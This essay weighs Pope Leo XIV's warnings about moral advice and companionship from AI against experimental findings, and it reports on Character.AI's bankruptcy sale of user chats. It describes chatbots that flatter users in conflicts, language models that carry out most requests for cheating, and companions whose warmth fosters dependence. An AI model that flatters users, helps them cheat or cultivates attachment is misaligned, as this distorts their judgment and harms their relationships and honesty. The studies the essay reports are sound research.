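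Reluctance to ask a chatbot for moral advice also seems weaker among people who have read its answers. In a further experiment by Meincke and colleagues with 642 people, 72.6% of choices favoured a human expert over ChatGPT when participants had seen only the dilemmas. When participants read both answers, 53.2% of choices favoured the human's if the answers were labelled by source, and 46.3% if they were not. The first group said which adviser they would want and the others said which advice was more useful, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But they suggest that many people object more to the idea of moral advice from a machine than to the advice itself.

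### Asking and deferring

Under the Catechism's teaching on conscience, people facing a difficult decision should seek competent advice. A man who asks his priest whether to move his mother into a nursing home, considers the answer and then decides has made the decision himself, even if he does exactly what the priest suggested. If he stops thinking once he hears the answer, he has delegated the decision. The same is true if he asks a friend or a chatbot, and an observer could not tell from the transcript whether he had decided or delegated.

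Philosophers call the second case moral deference. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) explains why it seems stranger than other kinds of deference. It is sensible to believe that there are more than four phases of matter because a physicist says so, but odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because your best friend says so, since you would hold a moral view without seeing what makes it true. If you weigh your friend's reasons, you can come to see why the view is true, even if your friend is unreliable.

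The three psychologists tested which of these things people do with a chatbot. In one of their dilemmas, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants rated what the seller should do on a 100-point scale, talked to an AI adviser about other problems, and then saw its recommendation to take the $300. One group also got plausible reasons, such as the useful things an extra $100 could buy. A second group got no reasons, only a restatement of the facts to make the message equally long. A third got absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated.

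Among the 663 participants, the recommendation without reasons was as persuasive as the one with plausible reasons. Across those two groups, the average answer moved about eight points towards breaking the promise. Participants given absurd reasons moved about seven points the other way. People apparently checked the advice for obvious faults and moved towards it if they found none. Landes and colleagues call this a "seems good enough" rule of thumb.

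An eight-point shift is modest and leaves most of each person's original judgment in place. The plausible reasons were also rather weak, so a better argument might have had more effect than a recommendation without reasons. The tendency is not limited to advice from machines. In an earlier experiment in the same series, people followed the advice equally whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a human with a doctorate in philosophy, although they rated the human as more trustworthy. In another, 490 people used an adviser that gave either sensible answers or ridiculous ones, such as daily interpretive dance as a remedy for lazy teammates. They noticed the difference in quality, but the two versions were equally persuasive when they then gave the same advice about a new dilemma.

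That last result is the most troubling for anyone who hopes users will learn which advisers to trust. It also matters because chatbots have not always given consistent advice. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT in slightly different words whether to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Someone who defers to such an adviser may reach a different moral conclusion depending on how they word the question.

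### Advice that takes the user's side

When a user describes a quarrel, chatbots often miss the other person's side because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Cheng and colleagues measured this in 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

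The Decoder gives an example from the study in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply described the person's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

To test how flattering answers affect people, the researchers had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. A randomly chosen half got a version that endorsed their actions about as readily as commercial models do, and the rest got one that disapproved. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves about 25% more in the right afterwards and were about 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in two experiments with imagined conflicts. In letters to the other party,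 75% of people who had received the critical response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one.

The flattering responses mentioned the other party's point of view much less often, which likely explains their effect. This omission bears on Leo's account of moral judgment, which includes "the recognition of the other as a person". It can harm users' judgment even if they do not defer to the machine's opinion. They may feel that they are thinking the quarrel through for themselves while the conversation keeps returning to their grievance.

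Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair. In one experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw their adviser as more objective, and telling them it was an AI did not protect them. In no. 100 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV lists this impression of objectivity among the features of AI that call for care, because it can lead users to forget that the answers reflect the cultural assumptions of those who designed and trained the system.

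The experiment compared an approving chatbot with a critical one and had no neutral condition, so part of the gap could come from the critical chatbot making people humbler. That would be encouraging for anyone who wants AI to help people see their faults. The participants were all American. The experiment also measured the effects immediately, so participants may still have made amends later.

### Getting a machine to do the cheating

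People can also delegate a moral choice without asking for advice, by giving a machine a task and not specifying how honestly to do it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a standard test of honesty. Participants privately watched ten rolls of a die and reported the results, earning from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Someone who always claimed a six would earn 60 cents, about 25 more than an honest participant could expect.

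Some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had to use a machine, and the researchers varied how they gave it instructions.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each result | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Stated what to report for each possible roll | 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | 50% |
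| A machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. People who turn a dial towards profit never have to put the lie into words, as they would if they wrote a rule that changes a two to a six, so they can tell themselves that they only expressed a preference.

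The 15% figure probably overstates the difference, because participants with the dial counted as honest only if they chose the most honest setting. Anyone one notch short counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers people reported instead of sorting people into categories.

In a later experiment, participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, as they would for a chatbot. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they were no more likely to ask it of machines than of human assistants. Köbis and colleagues report that human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although they earned more by complying. Language models carried out about 60% of such requests in a game about tax and 95% in the dice game. A person who delegates to another person relies on someone who also has a conscience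 and fairly often refuses. A model can refuse too if its developers have trained it to, but these models mostly did not.

This is some of the best evidence for Leo's concern, because it shows people cheating through a machine when nearly all of them would not cheat directly. It is weaker evidence that people will make a habit of delegating, because after trying both ways, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

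Other people may do little to discourage delegation. In games described in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants let a language model decide for them about 41% of the time when their partners could not tell. Partners who knew that someone had chosen to delegate were about as generous as they were when the model had taken over at random.

### Whether judgment weakens

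There is little evidence that relying on chatbots weakens a person's later moral judgment. The experiments on advice, flattery and cheating measured what people did or said at the time, not how well they judged for themselves months later. Landes and colleagues discuss the fear, shared by several philosophers, that people will lose this skill, but their own study measured changes of opinion.

The closest evidence is about bias. In 2025 the psychologists Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot found that people who repeatedly interacted with a slightly biased AI system became more biased themselves and underestimated how much it had influenced them. But the participants may have absorbed the bias without becoming worse at judging, just as a child can pick up a prejudice from her parents without losing the ability to think. A convincing test would randomly assign people to use or avoid chatbots for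 personal decisions over several months, then ask them all to judge new dilemmas without help.

Leo still warns in no. 100 that the ease of getting results from AI can encourage a search for "ready-made answers" and weaken a person's own creativity and judgment. In February 2026 he urged the priests of his own diocese, Rome, not to have AI prepare their homilies, the sermons they give at Mass. He compared intelligence to a muscle that wastes away without use. He also said that a homily is a way of sharing faith, which AI can never do.

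The second of these reasons is stronger. Parishioners want to hear what their own priest believes about the Gospel, so the homily has to come from him. This reason also counts against the books of ready-made sermons that priests have used for centuries. The comparison with a muscle is a plausible prediction, but it has not been tested on preachers. It applies less to a priest who asks a chatbot about the history of a parable and then writes the homily himself.

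### How advice might sharpen a conscience

Leo hopes in no. 198 that AI systems with good values might help people listen to their consciences, and he concedes in no. 100 that simulated words of advice can be "at times genuinely helpful". He does not explain how, but the experiments offer some clues.

In the sycophancy study, people whose chatbot challenged them about real quarrels came away more ready to make amends than those whose chatbot approved. In an experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, which Landes and colleagues cite, short conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the reduction had not significantly faded two months later. Conspiracy theories are mostly mistakes about facts, but many bad moral decisions also start from a mistake about facts, such as what a colleague said.

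Advocates of artificial moral advisers often want them to work like Socrates, who questioned people about their beliefs instead of telling them what to think. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes proposals for systems that challenge a user's assumptions and let her reach her own conclusion. A chatbot could ask the woman who is angry with her sister how the sister would tell the story, and what she herself would regret in ten years. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers who compared GPT-4 with Appiah, suggested to Scientific American that a user could also request arguments in the style of several thinkers, such as Appiah and Mother Teresa. Reading several arguments would at least make the user less likely to assume that only one answer is possible.

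Asking a chatbot what is right could help most when people have nobody suitable to ask. A teenager who is ashamed of something may tell a chatbot before she tells a parent, and a nurse on a night shift cannot convene an ethics committee. Their alternative is often no advice, and people who follow their conscience without advice can be very wrong.

But a Socratic adviser takes more effort to use than one that simply answers, and users can leave. If they prefer a chatbot that flatters them and keep returning to it, a company that measures success by return visits has a reason to supply it. Users can also ask for a verdict, and the laptop experiment suggests that it will influence them even without reasons. A sensible precaution is to write down one's own view before asking the chatbot for the best case against it.

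### Whose values the advice carries

Like any adviser, a chatbot has values, and it gets them partly through alignment, the work of making AI systems act on intended goals and values. Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, from which it absorbs many conflicting moral views. They then train it on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers by people or by other models applying written principles. This second stage makes the model much more likely to express some of those views than others. It can also teach the model to flatter if the people rating its answers prefer to be told they are right.

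Early systems made it clear whose values they reflected. A medical ethicist trained a program called MedEthEx by working through cases and scoring each possible response on four duties, such as respect for the patient's autonomy. The program then predicted what the same ethicist would say about new cases. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains that the program needed one definite answer per case, so it could not learn from two trainers who disagreed. A modern model learns from millions of people who disagree, and its developer has to decide how to handle their disagreement.

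Leo writes in no. 107 that a more moral AI "is not enough if that morality is determined by a few". He warns that those who control AI would then impose a moral vision that becomes the "invisible infrastructure" of their systems. He asks that people be able to discuss the ethical frameworks openly and hold them to shared standards of social justice. He also wants politics to be able to slow things down so that communities can still take part.

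A small change in a popular model reaches hundreds of millions of people on the same day, far more than a priest with odd views could mislead in one parish. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* warns that any moral leaning in ChatGPT could systematically affect the morality of society. Developers cannot avoid this problem by having a model report what most people think, because its answer may be wrong. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison between two older models' predictions and the average ratings of 940 people. The predictions differed clearly from the ratings in 52 of 60 situations, and the models tended to rate good acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse.

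Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents about the values they want their models to have. In its constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, Anthropic does not commit the model to any one ethical theory. It asks Claude to treat moral questions as open, to approach them with rigour and humility, and to protect users' ability to reason for themselves. By default, Claude should not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues such as abortion. Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming. By that standard, a person who would be embarrassed to find that a chatbot had been managing her friendships is relying on it in the wrong way.

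OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on neutrality. It tells models to present the strongest arguments for several positions on contested moral questions, but to say plainly that grave violations of human rights, such as slavery, are wrong. It also tells them not to flatter users or steer them towards an agenda. Both companies therefore say that the user should decide, and Leo would presumably approve of that.

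However, respect for autonomy can easily turn into the sycophancy that both documents reject. "It's your decision" is true of nearly everything a user might ask about, including whether to abandon a friend, and an adviser who says nothing more is not much help. Appiah's readers write to him because they want an opinion. A model that gives one spreads its developer's moral outlook, but always listing both sides implies that the question has no answer. No setting is neutral, and at present company employees choose which one a model uses.

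The documents meet part of no. 107, since anyone can read them and object. Both companies have also consulted outsiders. Anthropic drew up an experimental constitution in 2023 with the help of about 1,000 Americans, and OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries in 2025 and changed parts of its document. But each company chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt, while Leo is asking for something closer to a share in the decision.

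A critic might reply that the Church is badly placed to complain, because a small number of men decide its moral teaching too. The comparison is partly fair, but a Catholic who asks a priest about divorce knows whose teaching she will hear and can find the arguments for and against it in a library. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question may think she is hearing no one's view in particular.

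Publishing a value does not guarantee that a model will act on it. In the dice experiments, Köbis and colleagues tried adding a general reminder, drawn from the stated values of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity. A direct order never to misreport a die roll, attached to the user's own instructions, worked best, but a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one.

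## AI companions and impersonal relationships

In September, Leo XIV also worried that relationships are becoming less personal, a concern he had explained in no. 100 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. He writes that AI imitations of empathy, friendship and even love can be engaging and sometimes helpful, but create only the appearance of a relationship. Less discerning users may forget that they are not talking to a person. He is more worried that people will "gradually lose the very desire to form genuine human connections".

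A person can lose that desire without believing anything false. A man may know his companion is software and still find, after a year of talking to it, that phoning his brother feels like too much effort. Leo thinks the risk is greatest for people who lack real relationships. They are also the people a chatbot could help most, because it may be the only company they have on many days.

Leo XIV (2026) had written about the subject at more length in January in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, his message for the Church's annual day on communications. He pointed out that the Greek word for a person originally meant the face and that the Latin word suggests the sound of a voice. He called the face and the voice sacred because God made human beings to converse with him. He warned that chatbots that are always available and excessively "affectionate" can become "hidden architects of our emotional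 states". People who replace friends with them surround themselves with "a world of mirrors" and miss the chance to meet others, "who are always different from ourselves".

That last objection would still apply even if chatbots made everyone happier. Friends get bored, disagree and sometimes need help, and Leo thinks people have to learn to live with such differences. He asked platforms not to pursue profit alone, and said appropriate regulation can protect people from becoming emotionally attached to chatbots.

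### How a chatbot becomes a companion

An AI companion is a chatbot designed as a friend, partner or confidant, or one that a user treats that way. The underlying model may be the same one that powers an office assistant. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues turned GPT-4 into a companion called Jessie. They gave it written instructions to be caring and friendly without gushing. To give it a memory, they had GPT-4 summarise what it had learned about the user after every ten messages, in at most 200 words, and fed the summary into later conversations. If the user went quiet for two minutes, Jessie asked whether they were still there.

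A commercial companion is also available at any hour, and it usually takes the user's side, as the research on sycophancy found. To test which features matter, De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all built on GPT-4. Fifteen minutes with Jessie, the companion, lowered loneliness by 8.7 points on a 100-point scale. An assistant instructed to stay formal lowered it by 2.1 points, and one that could only handle grammar, sums and unit conversions made no difference. Users' average rating of how heard they felt was 71 out of 100 with Jessie and 25 with the formal assistant. Feeling heard explained more of the difference in loneliness than how competently the chatbot talked.

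A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations may matter less than one would expect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave some participants a chatbot with this kind of memory and found that it had little effect on most outcomes. Participants felt that a warm chatbot was tailored to them even without this memory.

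Most companion apps offer basic conversation free and charge for extras, so a company earns more if users stay long enough to want them. It loses a customer when a subscriber joins a choir, makes friends there and stops opening the app. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with professional ones such as ChatGPT. Replika, one of the best-known companions, has advertised that it "genuinely cares about you", and about half of its users reportedly have a romantic relationship with it.

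People also find companionship in chatbots that are not marketed as companions. In a survey of 2,028 British adults, Kirk and colleagues found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose systems. They also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones behaved more as if they wanted a relationship with the user.

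### What the experiments found

The best evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness comes from short experiments. De Freitas and colleagues assigned people to different 15-minute activities and measured their loneliness before and after on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Activity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was a person | 42.7 | 32.8 |
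| Talking to another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot did about as well as a human, though the human was a stranger from an online labour market rather than a friend. Each group had only 32 to 58 people, and the change for YouTube could be due to chance.

The researchers then had 314 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. Loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it. But 362 people who only answered a daily questionnaire also became less lonely over the week, and the gap between the two groups did not widen. The conversations seem to have eased loneliness each day without the benefits building up.

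Longer experiments have been less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports on 296 first-year students who spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. A fellow student can become a friend, or at least someone to sit with in lectures, which may be why texting a stranger had no advantage over a chatbot after 15 minutes but did after two weeks.

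Trials have also given little support to the opposite fear, that companions damage people's social lives. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial comparing a companion chatbot with word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming.

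Kirk and colleagues came closest to testing whether people's desires change. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned one version to each of the 2,028 adults, who talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because users had begun to like the colder versions more. Yet those with warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and their desire for future AI companionship was about 6 points higher.

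The researchers describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern also seen in addiction. Over the month, 23% of participants showed it to some degree. Warmth caused about one additional case for every 23 people given a warm version rather than a cold one. Moderate warmth was the most attractive setting, and typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to it. A developer who chooses a model by first impressions will therefore tend to choose one that people grow attached to, even if those people would have come to like a plainer one.

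This supports part of Leo's account, because people can come to want an artificial companion without getting much from it. It does not show that they come to want other people's company less. After four weeks, participants with warm chatbots were no lonelier, no more isolated and no better off than those with cold ones, though a month may be too short to show the gradual loss Leo describes.

### Heavy users and cause and effect

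In the trial that most alarmed people, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and socialising slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

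Worryingly, people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, so the trial, like a survey, could not show whether longer use caused these outcomes. A man whose girlfriend left him in the second week, for example, might have talked to ChatGPT more because he was lonely.

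Surveys of companion users can't easily show whether the apps cause loneliness, because lonely people are more likely to want a companion. Suppose 100 lonely people score 60 on a loneliness scale and 100 contented people score 30. Half of the lonely people download a companion, which lowers their score to 55. A survey of all 200 would then find that users average 55 and non-users 40. The app would seem to make people lonelier, even though it made every user less lonely.

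Surveys can also make companions seem more helpful than they are. People who found a companion useless have usually deleted it before anyone asks them about it, and those who write glowing reviews may be unusual. De Freitas and colleagues found that Replika reviews mentioning loneliness averaged 4.7 stars, compared with 4.0 for the rest. This shows that some lonely people like the app, but not that it made them less lonely.

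*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, a popular companion service, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being.

The link between chatbot use, less time with people and lower well-being is weak. Users whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores around the average) spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. Each additional standard deviation of time with people was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a well-being loss of roughly 0.02 standard deviations, which hardly anyone would notice. The researchers measured time with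 people only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether chatbots had displaced friends or filled the gap after friends moved away. Also, 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform.

The study is more informative about habit. Of the 331 people still using chatbots after a year, 217 described the relationship in terms of companionship, up from 173. Intensive early use predicted later companionship, including among people who had not been looking for it. Someone can evidently start using a chatbot for fun or for practical tasks and end up confiding in it. But about a quarter of those who returned to the study had stopped using chatbots.

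None of the trials provides much evidence about the heaviest users. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged just over five minutes of use a day, and most had never used a companion app. Researchers also could not get ethics approval to assign lonely teenagers to use one for five hours a night.

### Character.AI

Small trials also miss rare but severe harms. If a companion drove one user in 100,000 to suicide, a trial with 1,000 participants would almost certainly include no cases, but a service with 21 million users would have about 210. The first evidence of such harms is likely to come from families and their lawyers.

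Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users create characters with their own personalities and publish them for others to talk to. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the company faces investigations in several countries and lawsuits alleging that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm. Megan Garcia of Florida filed the best-known suit. Her son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024, aged 14, after months of conversations with one of the company's characters. A lawsuit doesn't prove what caused a death, and a child may turn to a chatbot because he is already in trouble, but a human friend who heard him talk about killing himself could have told his mother.

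In 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company called these steps "more conservative than our peers" (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). This year it added measures to direct users to help when they mention suicide or self-harm.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put itself up for sale. Its assets included users' chats with its characters. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the sale was to cover more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Some of the children had told "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. The records also included the company's internal risk scores for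 users it had flagged.

The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it on 14 November. It offered $10 million in cash, and the company asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer confidential. The proposed agreement did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that Character.AI had promised users it would not sell their data and that state law forbids the sale. They asked the court to at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information from the sale.

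Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said the platform will keep running and user information will move with it so people can keep their characters and chat histories. The buyer will not get the accounts or data of under-18s. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

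Excluding minors' accounts meets the most urgent objection, though perhaps not all of it. The states also wanted to protect chats that users wrote *as* minors, and someone who confided in a character at 16 may be 18 now. For adults, privacy and companionship conflict because a companion needs stored conversations to remember its user. Creditors could auction those records, which they cannot do with a human friend's knowledge of her secrets, though the friend may still betray them. Deleting the records would protect her secrets but also erase much of what she thinks of as her friend.

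### Knowing people and judging them

Leo did not explain in September how impersonal relationships are connected with delegated decisions, but no. 114 of the encyclical suggests a link. He writes there that simple acts of care, such as reading to a child or keeping an elderly person company, "train us to recognize others as persons worthy of attention". In no. 198 he says that moral judgment includes recognising the other as a person. If he is right on both points, people who spend less time with others get less practice at judging fairly, and may then be more willing to let a machine judge for them.

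Nobody seems to have tested that whole chain. Zhang and colleagues recorded how much time users spent with people, but not how well they understood those people. The nearest evidence is from the sycophancy experiments, but participants in those became less willing to apologise after a one-sided conversation, which is different from losing a skill through lack of practice.

Contact with people is also not enough to make someone a good judge of them. Bail judges deal with defendants' cases all day, and many still predict rearrest less accurately than a formula does. Predicting whether a stranger will be arrested again may be a different skill from understanding someone. A head teacher who has known a pupil for four years can tell that he is lying to protect his brother. A lonely life would plausibly give her fewer chances to learn to notice such things, but this is a guess.

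The connection may be stronger in the other direction, with delegation weakening relationships. When a woman asks a chatbot instead of a friend whether she was unfair to her sister, the friend does not hear about the quarrel and may be slower to confide in her later. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that time spent with an AI companion is time lost with family and friends. Many American teenagers already have serious conversations with an AI instead of a person, but the surveys do not show how many would otherwise have talked to a friend and how many would have told nobody.
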